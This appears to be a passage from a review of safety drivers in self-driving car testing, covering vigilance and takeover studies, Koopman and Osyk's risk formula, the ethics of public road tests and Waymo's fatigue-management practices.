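Expectation seems to have mattered more. Afterwards, the participants rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle the object. Of the 46 with high trust, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 with low trust did. In an earlier analysis of the same drives, 95 percent of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, despite having heard that it would not. Having just hit something may have influenced these answers, so Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link between trust and crashing as an association, not proof of a cause.

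One theory is that a driver continually predicts how fast an obstacle should grow in the field of view, and acts when it grows faster than expected. A person who expects the car to brake late would therefore let it get closer to the obstacle before concluding that something is wrong. A safety driver faces the same problem when deciding whether to let the software react first.

Attention still mattered. About 70 percent of the drivers who crashed had looked at the road ahead relatively little during the preceding half-hour. They were looking at the road at the critical moment, but they may have paid too little attention earlier in the drive to understand what they saw. A camera that checked only gaze direction at that moment would have flagged almost none of them.

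### Falling asleep

In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* (2021), Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues tested whether supervising a self-driving car makes tired people drowsier than driving does. At a NASA laboratory, 59 people each completed two simulated drives of about 48 minutes, in random order. In one they drove, and in the other they kept their hands on the wheel and monitored the car while it drove itself. The participants had kept to their usual sleep habits and slept about six hours a night on average.

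Electrodes recorded slow rolling eye movements, a sign that a person is falling asleep. After each drive, the participants rated their sleepiness and took a five-minute reaction test, in which a response slower than half a second counted as a lapse. The researchers ran the experiment three times with different people, the third time with music. Each pair of figures in the table gives the average for supervising, then the average for driving.

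| | First study (19 people) | Second study (20 people) | Third study, with music (20 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rolling eye movements during the drive | 14.5 / 5.0 | 6.9 / 0.8 | 5.8 / 0.8 |
| Sleepiness rating (higher is sleepier) | 6.9 / 5.4 | 6.6 / 5.5 | 5.9 / 4.7 |
| Reaction time after the drive (milliseconds) | 318 / 302 | 294 / 273 | 265 / 263 |
| Lapses after the drive | 2.3 / 1.0 | 1.7 / 0.6 | 0.5 / 0.8 |

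The eye movements are the strongest result, because the difference was large and appeared in all three studies. The slower reactions are less important, because the difference was statistically significant only in the second study, and at 45 mph a delay of 20 milliseconds adds less than half a metre to the distance travelled. Lapses would matter more on a road, and they more than doubled in the two studies without music. They did not increase in the study with music, although people still became sleepier.

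No participant had to take over, so Flynn-Evans and colleagues could not tell whether drowsy supervisors would have missed a real failure. The road was also flat, rural and monotonous, so the study is more relevant to highway trucks than to city robotaxis.

A smaller experiment in a real vehicle was more reassuring about safety drivers. In *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2023), Figalová, Bieg and colleagues tested 23 people on a German track for 17 minutes each in manual, Level 2 and Level 3 driving. Participants were sleepier than in manual driving when they believed that the car would ask for help in good time, as at Level 3. When they had to supervise constantly and catch failures themselves, as at Level 2, neither sleepiness nor mental workload differed significantly from manual driving.

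Safety drivers supervise constantly, so the Level 2 result is the relevant one. Responsibility may keep people alert, at least for a while. But 17 minutes is hardly long enough to test this, and the participants had never used an automated vehicle before, so novelty may have kept them awake.

### Responding late

People who supervise automation also tend to act later than people who are driving. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers responding to hazards made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later under Level 2 automation than in manual driving, and came closer to a collision. When driving manually, most acted before the hazard had fully developed.

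Much of the research on late responses measures takeover time. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. In a typical study, a person sits in a simulator with hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals, often reading or using a phone. Researchers measure the time from an alarm or critical event until the person brakes, steers or presses a button. Mean takeover times for 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. At 45 mph, a car travels about 55 metres in that time.

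The mean is less informative than the differences between conditions. The table gives average differences from experiments that compared two conditions directly.

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard | +1.35 |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 |
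| Car requests a takeover, compared with no request | −0.58 |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 |

The first row shows that takeover time depends on how much time people have, rather than being a fixed human limit. When nothing is urgent, they check mirrors and settle into position first. Liang (2025) notes that a longer time budget generally goes with a slower but better takeover. A short takeover time can be a bad sign, because people act fastest in emergencies and may then brake or swerve too hard.

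These figures do not carry over to a safety driver who must notice a *silent failure*, in which the system makes a mistake without detecting it. In such a case, takeover time has three parts:

takeover time = time to notice + time to judge that the car will not cope + time to act

When an alarm sounds, the driver has little left to notice and no need to decide whether to intervene, and mainly has to act. When the automation fails silently, the driver must notice the problem, decide whether to intervene, and then act, and there is no natural limit on how long the first two steps can take. Had Vasquez not looked up in Tempe, she would not have noticed the problem until the impact.

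People responded more slowly without a takeover request in experiments that varied only the request. In the meta-analysis, averages from conditions without a request were slightly shorter, at 2.40 seconds against 2.75, but this does not show that silent failures are easier to handle. Only 34 of the 520 averages came from such conditions, and those studies were mostly of Level 2 systems, whose drivers were already supposed to be watching.

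The meta-analysis left out studies that required a hand on the wheel, so its averages may be too long for a safety driver who is watching the road with hands and feet in position. They may also be too short, because it included averages that omit people who never responded, and a developer needs to worry about those people. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes depend on the rare extreme delays and that their results cannot establish how much time is safe.

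The Gothenburg scenario gives the clearest evidence of how much an alarm helps. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) reports a later test in which an automated system asked drivers to take over before the same kind of obstacle appeared. None of them crashed, although they had been free to stop watching the road until the request, while the drivers in the earlier experiments had been supervising throughout. A person who gets a clear and timely request may therefore be safer than one who is supposed to be watching but gets no request. Developers cannot always provide safety drivers with such a request, because the failures that matter most are the ones their software does not recognise.

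Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers on public roads by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 assistance. After excluding planned manoeuvres, such as turns and stops at red lights, they analysed 6,206. Many of these takeovers happened without a request from the car, so they measured responses relative to the moment the system switched off. In about two-thirds of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they had started before that moment.

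They found that the danger often kept growing after the assistance switched off. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at that point. In 78.5 percent of these cases, the shortest *time to collision*, the time left before impact if neither vehicle changed speed, was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. A log that marks a takeover as complete when the system disengages therefore understates how long the car takes to get out of danger.

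Wang and Zhou also modelled how drivers brake when they are in control. Drivers were more likely to take over when the automated car was closing in faster than the model predicted for a human driver. This fits the idea that people judge automation against how they would drive themselves. The data set includes only takeovers that happened, so it cannot show how often drivers should have intervened but did not.

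### Do the results apply to professionals?

Few studies have examined professional safety drivers, and none of the experiments described so far exposed them to a silent failure. In interviews by Chu and colleagues, safety drivers in China described their attention, but the study did not measure it. Figalová and colleagues cite a 2020 study of professional drivers' task load under Level 2 and Level 3 automation, but driving professionally is different from supervising a prototype.

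*Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest measurement, from Sydney, where seven people acted as safety drivers over 25 laps of an urban route. An infrared camera tracked which way their heads were turned, and software compared this with the positions of nearby cars and pedestrians. At a busy junction, the software classed attention as low on 10 of the 25 laps, and the researchers observed that attention fell gradually as people grew used to the technology. The sample was very small, however, and head direction is a rough guide to where someone is looking. The study was mainly intended to test the measuring system.

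Professionals will probably do better than the volunteers in these experiments, because they know they are testing an unfinished system and have no other purpose in the car. Early in a programme they also take over often, so failures don't come to seem rare. Employers try to teach them to distrust the automation, and the drivers in Gothenburg who distrusted it all avoided the obstacle. Practice can also help. In one experiment described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, several hundred practice trials made detection nearly automatic, and performance then held steady through the session. However, road hazards vary much more than laboratory signals, so safety drivers may not get enough practice with any one kind to reach that point.

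Other differences make the job harder than the experiments. Most of the sessions described here lasted two hours or less, and the simulator and test-track drives lasted less than an hour. Uber's drivers in 2018 could spend up to ten hours at the wheel. Safety drivers also supervise the same system for months, which gives them time to learn its weaknesses but also to see it handle the same junction correctly again and again. If trust grows with uneventful experience, the distrust that protected some drivers in Gothenburg will be hardest to maintain when the software is nearly ready.

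Training and surveillance have not reliably prevented lapses. Mackworth's research began because trained airmen were missing submarines, the Gothenburg participants had just heard about the limitation they then failed to handle, and Google's employees knew they were on camera. Some of Uber's trained drivers used their phones despite the ban. Companies can take stronger measures, such as shorter shifts and live monitoring of the driver's gaze, but none of these experiments tested these measures on working safety drivers.

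These figures should therefore not be generalized beyond the people and conditions studied. The 28 percent of participants who crashed in Gothenburg did so in a single, deliberately awkward event, and a professional might do much better, so the figure does not estimate how often a safety driver would miss a failure. The evidence that safety drivers will miss some failures is far stronger than the evidence for any particular rate. Anyone calculating the risk of a road test also has to allow for a rate that may rise as the software improves.

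## Calculating the risk of a supervised road test

Most of the danger in a supervised test drive comes from cases where the driving system makes a dangerous mistake and the safety driver fails to correct it. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) therefore treats the car and the driver as one system. It proposes a safety case for the test programme itself, which a developer would have to make while its software is unfinished.

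### Three claims

The safety case makes three claims:

1. The supervisor is alert and able to respond to a failure in time.
2. The supervisor handles the failure adequately.
3. The pattern of failures is one that a human can supervise effectively.

The first claim was false in Tempe, and it can be false even when the driver is watching the road, as in the Gothenburg experiments. The second claim is false if the driver reacts in time but does the wrong thing, such as swerving away from a cyclist into oncoming traffic.

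The third claim concerns how the software tends to fail, which a developer has to know to make its case, however good its drivers are. If a car sometimes veers out of its lane and the driver has half a second to correct it, even a perfectly alert driver will probably be too late. A car that makes one dangerous mistake a year is also hard to supervise, because few people could stay ready for that long.

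### The formula and what it leaves out

The central calculation multiplies two quantities:

rate of unmitigated failures = rate of dangerous ADS failures × probability that the supervisor fails to correct one

A dangerous ADS failure is a mistake that would cause harm if nobody intervened. Multiplying the number of these failures per mile by the probability that the safety driver fails to correct one gives the number of uncorrected dangerous failures per mile. The probability includes both late and wrong responses. If a driver responds too late to 1 failure in 100 and mishandles 1 in 100 of the rest, the driver fails to correct about 1 in 50.

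Koopman and Osyk write that the total failure rate *includes* this product, so the total may also include other sources of harm. One is the mistaken takeover, in which a driver brakes hard for a hazard that the car was already handling and may cause a rear-end collision. Suppose, with invented figures, that drivers take over needlessly once every 100 miles and that 1 in 20,000 of these takeovers causes a crash. That adds one crash every two million miles. Telling drivers to intervene sooner would lower the product but could increase the rate of crashes from mistaken takeovers.

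The formula also counts failures rather than injuries. Stopping for no reason and not braking for a pedestrian each count as one failure, and some failures end harmlessly because another road user gets out of the way. To estimate injuries or deaths, a developer would have to multiply again, for each kind of failure, by the chance that it hurts or kills someone if uncorrected.

A safety driver's average miss rate can also mislead, because it depends on the mix of failures the software produces. Suppose that 90 percent of a car's dangerous failures are obvious and the driver misses 1 in 1,000 of them, while the other 10 percent are subtle and the driver misses 1 in 10. Overall, the driver misses about 1 in 92. If engineers then fix every obvious failure, the software fails only a tenth as often, but the rate of uncorrected failures drops by just 8 percent, because nearly all of those were subtle.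 The driver's average miss rate rises to 1 in 10, even though the driver is as attentive as before.

The risk therefore depends partly on whether the car and the driver tend to struggle with the same things. Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who advised Google's self-driving project in its early years, expects their errors to be reasonably independent (*Safety Drivers for Robocars*, 2018). He thinks drivers may even be more careful in the complex situations where the car is more likely to fail. This is plausible at a busy junction, where the driver can see the difficulty, but less plausible for a dark object on an unlit road, which is hard for both cameras and people to detect.

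### A worked example

All the figures in this table are invented. They describe one car at three stages of development.

| | Early system | Improved system | Mature system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ADS failures | 1 per 1,000 miles | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 per 1,000,000 miles |
| Share the driver fails to correct | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2 |
| Unmitigated failures | 1 per 1,000,000 miles | 1 per 500,000 miles | 1 per 2,000,000 miles |

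The improved system fails a tenth as often as the early one, but testing it is twice as risky because the safety driver misses 20 times as large a share of the failures. If that share had risen only tenfold, to 1 in 100, the risk would have stayed the same. In general, supervised testing becomes riskier whenever the driver's miss rate grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks.

This has a limit, because a driver can miss at most all of the failures. Even if the driver of the mature system slept through every trip, it would have one uncorrected failure per million miles, the same as the early system with a very attentive driver.

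Whether these rates are acceptable depends on how they compare with those of human drivers. Templeton estimates that human drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, one injury crash every 2 million and one death every 80 million. If every uncorrected failure led to a police-reported crash, the improved system would crash about as often as people do, and the other two systems would crash less often. But the table doesn't show whether those crashes would be more or less severe than human drivers' crashes.

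The formula can also be rearranged to calculate how reliable a safety driver must be. Templeton cites reports that Uber's cars needed help about once every 13 miles, and Google's about once every 80,000. Suppose every one of those events had been a dangerous failure. To stay within one uncorrected failure per 500,000 miles, Uber's drivers could have missed no more than about 1 in 38,000, and Google's about 1 in 6. Most such events are probably not dangerous, and the two companies may have counted them differently, so these figures show only how widely the required reliability can vary.

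### Why supervision may need to tighten

Koopman and Osyk divide a system's progress into five regions.

| Region | Dangerous failures | Effect on supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frequent | The driver should end the test, and the car should not be on a public road |
| 2 | Moderately frequent, but the car works most of the time | The driver expects trouble and tends to stay alert; the main risks are a poor response and eventual fatigue |
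| 3 | Infrequent | The driver may lose focus, while failures are still common enough to be a serious danger |
| 4 | Very infrequent, and the car detects most of them | Even a fairly disengaged driver may cope, if the car gives enough warning |
| 5 | Practically none | The driver is there in case this belief is wrong, and it is hard to know how well they would respond |

Koopman and Osyk call region 3 the "valley of degraded supervision", and the improved system in the invented example is in it. They argue that a developer entering the valley should check more rigorously that drivers are watching, keep training them and revise the safety case as the failure rate falls. The need for these measures eases only when the car, by itself, is nearly as safe as a human driver. A manager who sees the car making fewer mistakes might reasonably think the opposite, that the drivers need less support, and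 Uber had cut its crews to one person before the Tempe crash.

A car can move back and forth between the regions. It may rarely fail on suburban streets but fail much more often downtown. After months of smooth driving, a software update can introduce a new fault that returns failures to an earlier rate, while the driver's trust stays the same. A developer that judges maturity from a fleet-wide average could miss both problems.

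Templeton suspects that a similar "valley of danger" exists, but disagrees about the least mature systems. People supervise cruise control without trouble because they have to intervene so often, so he concludes that no system is too poor to test with a safety driver. The comparison seems weak. Cruise control never steers or stops at a red light, so its user knows exactly which tasks remain. An immature ADS may handle ten red lights and run the eleventh. Frequent failures keep a driver alert, but the driver may not always have enough time to respond.

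### What would test the curves

Koopman and Osyk illustrate the regions with two sets of hypothetical curves. In one, drivers supervise relatively poorly, and for part of the car's development the test is more dangerous than an ordinary car with an ordinary driver. In the other, they supervise better and the test stays safer throughout. The curves show that a valley could exist, but not how deep it is or the failure rate at which it begins. Experiments on human monitoring support the general direction of the curves, but none has measured the whole curve for professional safety drivers.

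Road records could supply some of the data. For each software version, a developer would need the number of dangerous failures and the number its drivers failed to correct. Counterfactual simulation could help it decide which takeovers had prevented harm. But collecting enough data would take many miles. With the improved system in the example, a fleet would average one uncorrected failure every 500,000 miles, so it would have to drive 10 million miles to see about 20. An estimate based on 20 events could still be wrong by roughly half, and the engineers would have changed the software many times while the fleet was driving those miles.

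Staging failures would be a quicker way to find out how often safety drivers miss an incident. Templeton suggests testing people on the road or in simulators. If drivers caught every one of 150 staged failures, a developer could be about 95 percent confident that they miss fewer than 1 in 50. To be as confident that they miss fewer than 1 in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 without a miss.

But the staged failures would also have to be as rare as real ones, since rarity is the supposed cause of the problem. At one per 10,000 miles, a driver covering 100 miles a shift would meet one every 100 shifts, and 150 staged failures would take 15,000 shifts. A more practical experiment would randomly assign professional drivers to several failure rates, all higher than the real one, for weeks at a time. If their miss rate rose steeply as failures became rarer, that would be good evidence for the valley,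 though extending the curve to still rarer failures would involve some guesswork.

### Learner drivers and small fleets

Even a well-run test leaves some risk to the public. Templeton accepts this and asks whether the amount is tolerable. He compares the test car to a teenager learning to drive. Both start in a car park or on a track, soon learn all they can there, and then move to public roads with a supervisor, who in many driving-school cars has a second brake pedal. Society accepts the danger from teenagers because there is no other way to produce experienced drivers. The case for accepting it from test cars is arguably stronger, because a correction to the software can go to every car in the fleet, while a teenager's lesson helps only that teenager.

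He also points out where the comparison fails. Developers have billions of dollars, so they can afford precautions that a family cannot. People start out much better than robots at perception and decision-making. Safety driving also goes on for much longer than driving lessons and gets harder as the car improves. This last difference is especially important given the five regions, because it is easiest to stay alert beside someone who makes mistakes all the time, as an instructor does. The comparison is therefore a better argument for the earlier part of a test programme than for the valley that may follow.

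*A driver test for self driving cars* (Koopman, 2016) raises a different objection, that a self-driving car should not get even a learner's permit without evidence of a rigorous engineering process. Koopman was mainly answering people who thought a driving test should be enough to certify a self-driving car, but he applies the same reasoning to permits. A 12-year-old who handles a car brilliantly still cannot get a permit, even to drive with an adult, because a permit also requires maturity, which includes noticing that something is wrong, improvising and allowing for other people's mistakes. Software has no age to serve as a rough guide to these abilities, so Koopman would use the rigour of the engineering process instead.

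This argument is about when supervised testing should start. It allows testing by developers who can show that they have done the earlier work, but rules out using the safety driver as a substitute for that work.

Templeton proposes judging the risk of road tests against that of pizza delivery, which society allows even though delivery drivers endanger other people. He argues that if a test car and its safety driver together crash no more often than an ordinary driver, the test is no worse than a delivery and has a far more valuable purpose.

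The standard is sensible but hard to apply. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, explain that a fair comparison needs human drivers on similar roads, in similar weather and in similar vehicles. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile differs about fivefold between the safest and most dangerous types of road. They also note that Herzberg's death came well before a fatality would be expected at human crash rates. One death is too little evidence to establish Uber's true rate, but it gives little reason to think that the programme met the pizza standard.

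Templeton also argues that test fleets are small. His *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* (2018) describes a hypothetical car 80 times as deadly as a human driver, with one death per million miles. It would kill 100 people in its first 100 million miles. If the finished car had one death per 500 million miles, it would kill 2,000 people over a trillion miles, compared with 12,500 killed by human drivers. He estimates that delaying such cars by a year would cause 10,000 to 20,000 additional deaths in the United States alone.

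Some in the industry have reasoned similarly. After Herzberg's death, James Lentz, then head of Toyota North America, said that a hundred, 500 or a thousand people could die in such accidents as self-driving vehicles are developed (Silverman, 2018). Toyota nevertheless announced a pause in its own road testing that week.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result holds only if the finished car is much safer than human drivers and a delay in testing delays its widespread use by about as long. Templeton admits that if the technology never became safer than human drivers, nothing would make up for the harm done in testing it. His calculation also covers the technology as a whole, while an individual developer can take credit only for the lives its own tests save by bringing safer cars sooner. That number may be small if a competitor already runs driverless cars.

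The argument also does not justify omitting precautions that would delay a programme very little, such as a second crew member or a camera that someone monitors. Templeton agrees, and calls Uber's testing reckless. His policy is "aggressive development with reasonable prudence", under which companies should spend money to reduce risk wherever this does not slow them down.

### The objection about consent

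After the Tempe crash, John Simpson of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog said companies were using the public as "human guinea pigs". Planetizen's *The Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018) reports that his group wanted a national moratorium on public testing until there was a report on the crash. The industry replied that self-driving cars could prevent nearly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads.

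That reply is about the size of the benefit, so it does not answer a complaint about permission. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a critic who makes the point with a drug trial. If a new cancer drug killed some people in a trial, the critic argues, its maker could not escape the rules by saying that people die of cancer anyway.

Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, develop the medical comparison furthest. They want developers to adopt three rules from research on human subjects:

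- *Informed consent*: people should know that they are part of an experiment, what it is for and what its risks are, and have a real chance to opt out.
- *Standard of care*: the experiment should not deprive people of protection that already exists.
- *Adverse event reporting*: developers should report harm publicly, and might have to stop testing if it passes an agreed limit.

The consent rule is the hardest to apply on a street. A patient can decline a trial and keep their usual treatment, but a pedestrian can avoid a test car, even a clearly marked one, only by staying away from the roads it uses. Requiring everyone's agreement would end public testing, which Millar and Heppner do not want. They present their rules as a way to make necessary public tests safer.

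The standard of care is easier to apply. Millar and Heppner use it to criticise Uber for switching off the Volvo's own safety systems during tests. Their rule could also apply to the test car and its safety driver together. If the existing protection on a road is an ordinary, attentive driver in a modern car, the two should be at least as safe as that. This is close to Templeton's pizza standard, although he starts from the benefits of testing, while Millar and Heppner start from the rights of the people exposed to it.

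On consent, Templeton mainly argues that everyone imposes risks on strangers without asking. Replying to readers below his December 2018 article, he notes that truck drivers kill about 4,000 people a year while working, partly so that goods can arrive sooner than by rail. The reader who disagreed with him thought it wrong to risk one person's life without permission, even to save a hundred others, but accepted that people impose small risks all the time and that the law intervenes above a certain level of risk.

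This concession narrows the disagreement considerably. Supervised testing needs no more consent than ordinary driving if it is no more dangerous, but if it is more dangerous, the fact that people tolerate trucks does not justify it. Whether the testing is ethical then depends heavily on the safety driver's miss rate, which nobody has measured well.

Representatives could consent on the public's behalf. Fortune's *Self driving cars the first potentially deadly robots* (2015) proposes review boards like those that approve medical research, with members from the companies, the public, government, law and ethics. The boards would be attached to the companies, which might compromise their independence, but the law would regulate their membership and conduct. Legislatures can also consent for the public, and American states opened their roads to testing. But The Conversation's *Driverless cars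 what we've learned from experiments in San Francisco and Phoenix* observes that cities and citizens had little say. The people who gave permission often did not live on the test routes.

### Who bears the risk

A road test with a low total risk can still put an unfair share of that risk on some groups. Koopman and Widen warn that even if self-driving cars reduce deaths overall, they may increase them among pedestrians, road workers, children or people with disabilities, and that the same problem can arise during testing. They cite a researcher's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Many people might reject such a vehicle even though it would save 900 lives on balance.

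The basic formula adds all failures together, so a developer cannot use it to detect such a shift. The developer could instead calculate the rate separately for pedestrians, cyclists and people in cars, and require each group to be no worse off than in ordinary traffic. This would need even more data, since Templeton estimates about one pedestrian death for every 600 million miles of human driving. No test programme could measure a rate that low directly, so the developer would have to rely on near misses and staged tests.

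A small fleet limits the total risk nationwide, but it may concentrate that risk on a few streets that it drives repeatedly. People who regularly crossed North Mill Avenue in Tempe, for example, were far more exposed to Uber's cars than the average American. Koopman and Widen also question testing in disadvantaged areas, where people injured by a test car are likely to receive less compensation.

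People alive now also take a risk for the benefit of later road users. Templeton replies that many of the people saved will themselves be pedestrians. However, they will mostly be different pedestrians, and their benefit is less certain than the present risk. He agrees that vulnerable road users need special attention, and suggests making companies pay more for harming bystanders than for harming willing participants. That would give developers a reason to protect people outside the car, but it would compensate those people only after an injury.

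The developer usually makes the calculation itself, using its own estimates of how often its software fails and how well its drivers respond. Koopman told a committee of the US House of Representatives that companies have significant incentives to cut corners on safety at other road users' expense (*Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023). An outside reviewer could at least check whether the estimates are reasonable. Before it closed, Argo AI obtained an independent assessment of its testing against SAE's J3018 guidance, but in early 2024 Koopman and Widen found no active company that publicly said it followed the current version.

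## Selecting, training and monitoring safety drivers

A developer can try to reduce the share of failures its safety drivers miss by hiring carefully, training people well, limiting their hours and watching them at work. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually detailed account of how the company manages driver fatigue, with twenty measures that apply before, during and after a drive. Two industry guides cover the other topics, from hiring to what the crew does after a crash.

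### Hiring and training

In its 2019 practice, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) requires candidates to have three years' driving experience, no serious driving offence in the past three years, a clean drug test and a criminal background check. Interviewers also look for people who like new technology but are "not naively confident" that it works. This is sensible, since the drivers in Gothenburg who distrusted the automation all avoided the obstacle. But the consortium offers no evidence that an interview can identify such people, or that their distrust would last through months of smooth driving.

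Training starts in the classroom and on a closed course with ordinary driving skills, such as judging stopping distances and swerving without losing control. Trainees then learn each sensor's weaknesses and practise with the automation on a track, where actors play out scripted scenes. In the next stage, *fault injection*, instructors deliberately make the system fail and the trainee has to take over. Trainees must pass written and practical tests before they supervise a car on public roads, at first under an experienced colleague. They retake tests periodically, and refresher courses let them practise skills they rarely need on the road.

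Fault injection gives drivers practice with failures they might otherwise first encounter in traffic. However, trainees know that something is about to go wrong, so the training prepares them more to respond to a failure than to notice one after a week without any.

Safety drivers need to practise taking control because a takeover can cause a crash. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes a test driver in Mountain View, California, who took control after seeing a car on the left move abruptly towards the vehicle. The driver had been watching the road and acted promptly, but the vehicle, now under manual control, was in a collision that injured a motorcyclist.

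Drivers also learn on the job. *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (2024) reports that operators of an automated shuttle came to recognise patterns in its malfunctions and began taking over before these caused trouble. The manufacturer refused to release its operating data, so nobody outside the company can tell how many incidents the early takeovers prevented.

SAE's guide to road testing, J3018, incorporates the consortium's 2019 practice. It recommends pairing novice testers with experienced ones, and allows engineers to retune the software during a test only after a qualified person has judged the risk acceptable. The December 2020 edition of J3018 was still current in 2026, and the consortium has not replaced its 2019 practice. The consortium's newer training guide, AVSC (2026), is for remote assistants.

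Neither guide is binding by itself. According to Roads & Bridges' *AV Safety Consortium releases best practices for operator training, oversight* (2019), the consortium calls following its guide "entirely voluntary", although its members committed to supporting it in their own operations. Waymo joined the consortium only in February 2023. In *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024), Koopman argues that every company testing on public roads should conform to J3018, and that transport departments could endorse it instead of writing their own rules for drivers.

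### Waymo's fatigue programme during a shift

Waymo's programme aims to prevent fatigue, notice it when it occurs and reduce the danger once a driver is tired. Its five parts are education, awareness and reporting, live assessment of vigilance, added tasks to keep drivers engaged, and adaptive scheduling. Other companies employ the drivers on Waymo's behalf, and Favaro and colleagues write mostly about what an employer "should" or "may" do. Their account is therefore good evidence of how Waymo designed the programme but weaker evidence of what happens on every shift.

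The first measures against fatigue are education and scheduling. Drivers learn what causes fatigue, how to recognise it and how to sleep well. New drivers work with a colleague and work alone only after an assessment. If a driver's start time has to change, the employer should move it later in steps, for instance by two hours a day, because moving it earlier tends to disrupt sleep more.

When drivers begin or resume supervising, they rate how sleepy they have felt over the previous five minutes on a nine-point scale. A rating of 6 means "some signs of sleepiness". Employers are not supposed to use these ratings to judge performance, because that would give drivers a reason to exaggerate their alertness.

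During the drive, a camera system tracks the driver's eyelids, eyes and head. If it detects drowsiness or distraction, it can sound a tone, vibrate the seat and flash a light. It also sends live video to several remote staff, who independently rate the driver's drowsiness on a five-level scale. Closing the eyes for two seconds or longer is a sign of the fourth level, "very drowsy", and for over four seconds, the fifth. Remote staff also check every driver from time to time. They cannot tell which videos the software has flagged, so the flags do not influence their ratings.

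The added tasks are for quiet stretches of a drive. If a driver has gone too long or too far without commenting on the drive or using the controls, a recorded voice might ask about the current driving conditions, and the driver answers by pressing a button on the steering wheel. Waymo can vary the timing so that experienced drivers cannot predict the next question. It can also ask more often if a driver has recently answered slowly or missed a question.

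The table gives the main triggers and what should follow.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Self-rating of 6 or higher | Driver and supervisor consider an extra break, followed by a new rating; if fatigue persists, the supervisor may assign other work |
| Camera system detects drowsiness or distraction | Alert in the vehicle; several remote staff rate the video |
| One remote rater sees severe fatigue | Supervisor acts at once; other raters check the judgement |
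| One missed task | Another task |
| Second missed task | Call from support staff, live video or an audible alert; if fatigue seems high, the vehicle may pull over |
| Serious fatigue during a drive | Driver or supervisor may ask for someone to collect both driver and vehicle |
| Repeated fatigue | Review of the driver's schedule or more training; if these fail, restriction or suspension from the role |

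Much of this depends on drivers admitting that they are tired. Giving them work away from the road for the rest of the shift, rather than sending them home, makes that easier. The measure in the last row has the opposite effect, because a driver who keeps reporting fatigue may fear losing the job. Some of the Chinese drivers whom Chu and colleagues interviewed had a similar fear about accidents.

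### One person or two

Waymo lets qualified drivers work alone with some versions of its software. A second person roughly doubles the cost of staffing each car, and Favaro and colleagues argue that this person is not enough to guard against fatigue. Someone in the passenger seat cannot see the driver's face clearly and may be busy with other work. Waymo also learned from listening sessions with its drivers that they took pride in not looking tired, hesitated to report a colleague they liked and timed their breaks to suit the other person. Some relied on the colleague to tell them when they were tired.

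These findings are plausible, but Waymo doesn't report how common the problems were, and it saves money when drivers work alone. The findings also cover only one of the reasons for having a second person in the car. A colleague can watch the road or the computer, and makes it awkward for the driver to pick up a phone. Uber lost these benefits when it cut its crews from two people to one, and it brought the second person back after the Tempe crash.

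In June 2018, a lone Waymo safety driver appeared to doze off on a freeway in Mountain View after about an hour on the road, according to Quartz's *Waymo’s self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep*, which cites a report by The Information. He touched the accelerator, which switched off the automation, and did not respond to a bell or a second audible alert. The minivan hit the median, but the driver was unhurt and no other vehicle was involved. Waymo then assigned two people to each car on night shifts. A second person in the car might have missed the first signs of drowsiness, but would probably have noticed the bell.

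The consortium recommends a crew of at least two during early-stage testing, and Waymo had been reducing its crews as its software improved. Favaro and colleagues criticise existing guidance for suggesting that drivers of late-stage prototypes may need less specialised training. They argue that a better prototype leaves the driver with less to do, which may increase fatigue and complacency. This is also a reason to keep the second person late in testing, unless cameras and added tasks are equally effective. Neither Waymo nor the consortium cites a comparison of how many failures one-person and two-person crews miss.

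### Hours and breaks

The consortium suggests a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving, adjusted for the difficulty of the roads, the maturity of the system and how rested the driver is. It wants each company to set a maximum number of hours, but found no definitive research on the right maximum for safety drivers. It refers companies to American limits for other jobs, such as eight or nine hours of flying for pilots, 11 hours of driving for truckers and 12 hours for train crews.

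These limits may be too generous for someone whose main task is to watch. In Flynn-Evans and colleagues' simulator study, supervisors became drowsier than drivers within 48 minutes. Favaro and colleagues report that in Waymo's early trial with Google employees, in 2012 and 2013, careless behaviour occurred in 66 percent of sessions longer than 30 minutes, compared with 11 percent of those under 15 minutes.

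A longer session gives people more time to slip up at least once. But if the short sessions averaged ten minutes and carelessness occurred at a constant rate, a session would have to last about an hour and a half for the chance of a slip to reach 66 percent. Unless most of the long sessions lasted that long, people became more careless as they went on. The employees had only two hours of training and were using an early freeway system, so trained safety drivers may stay careful for longer.

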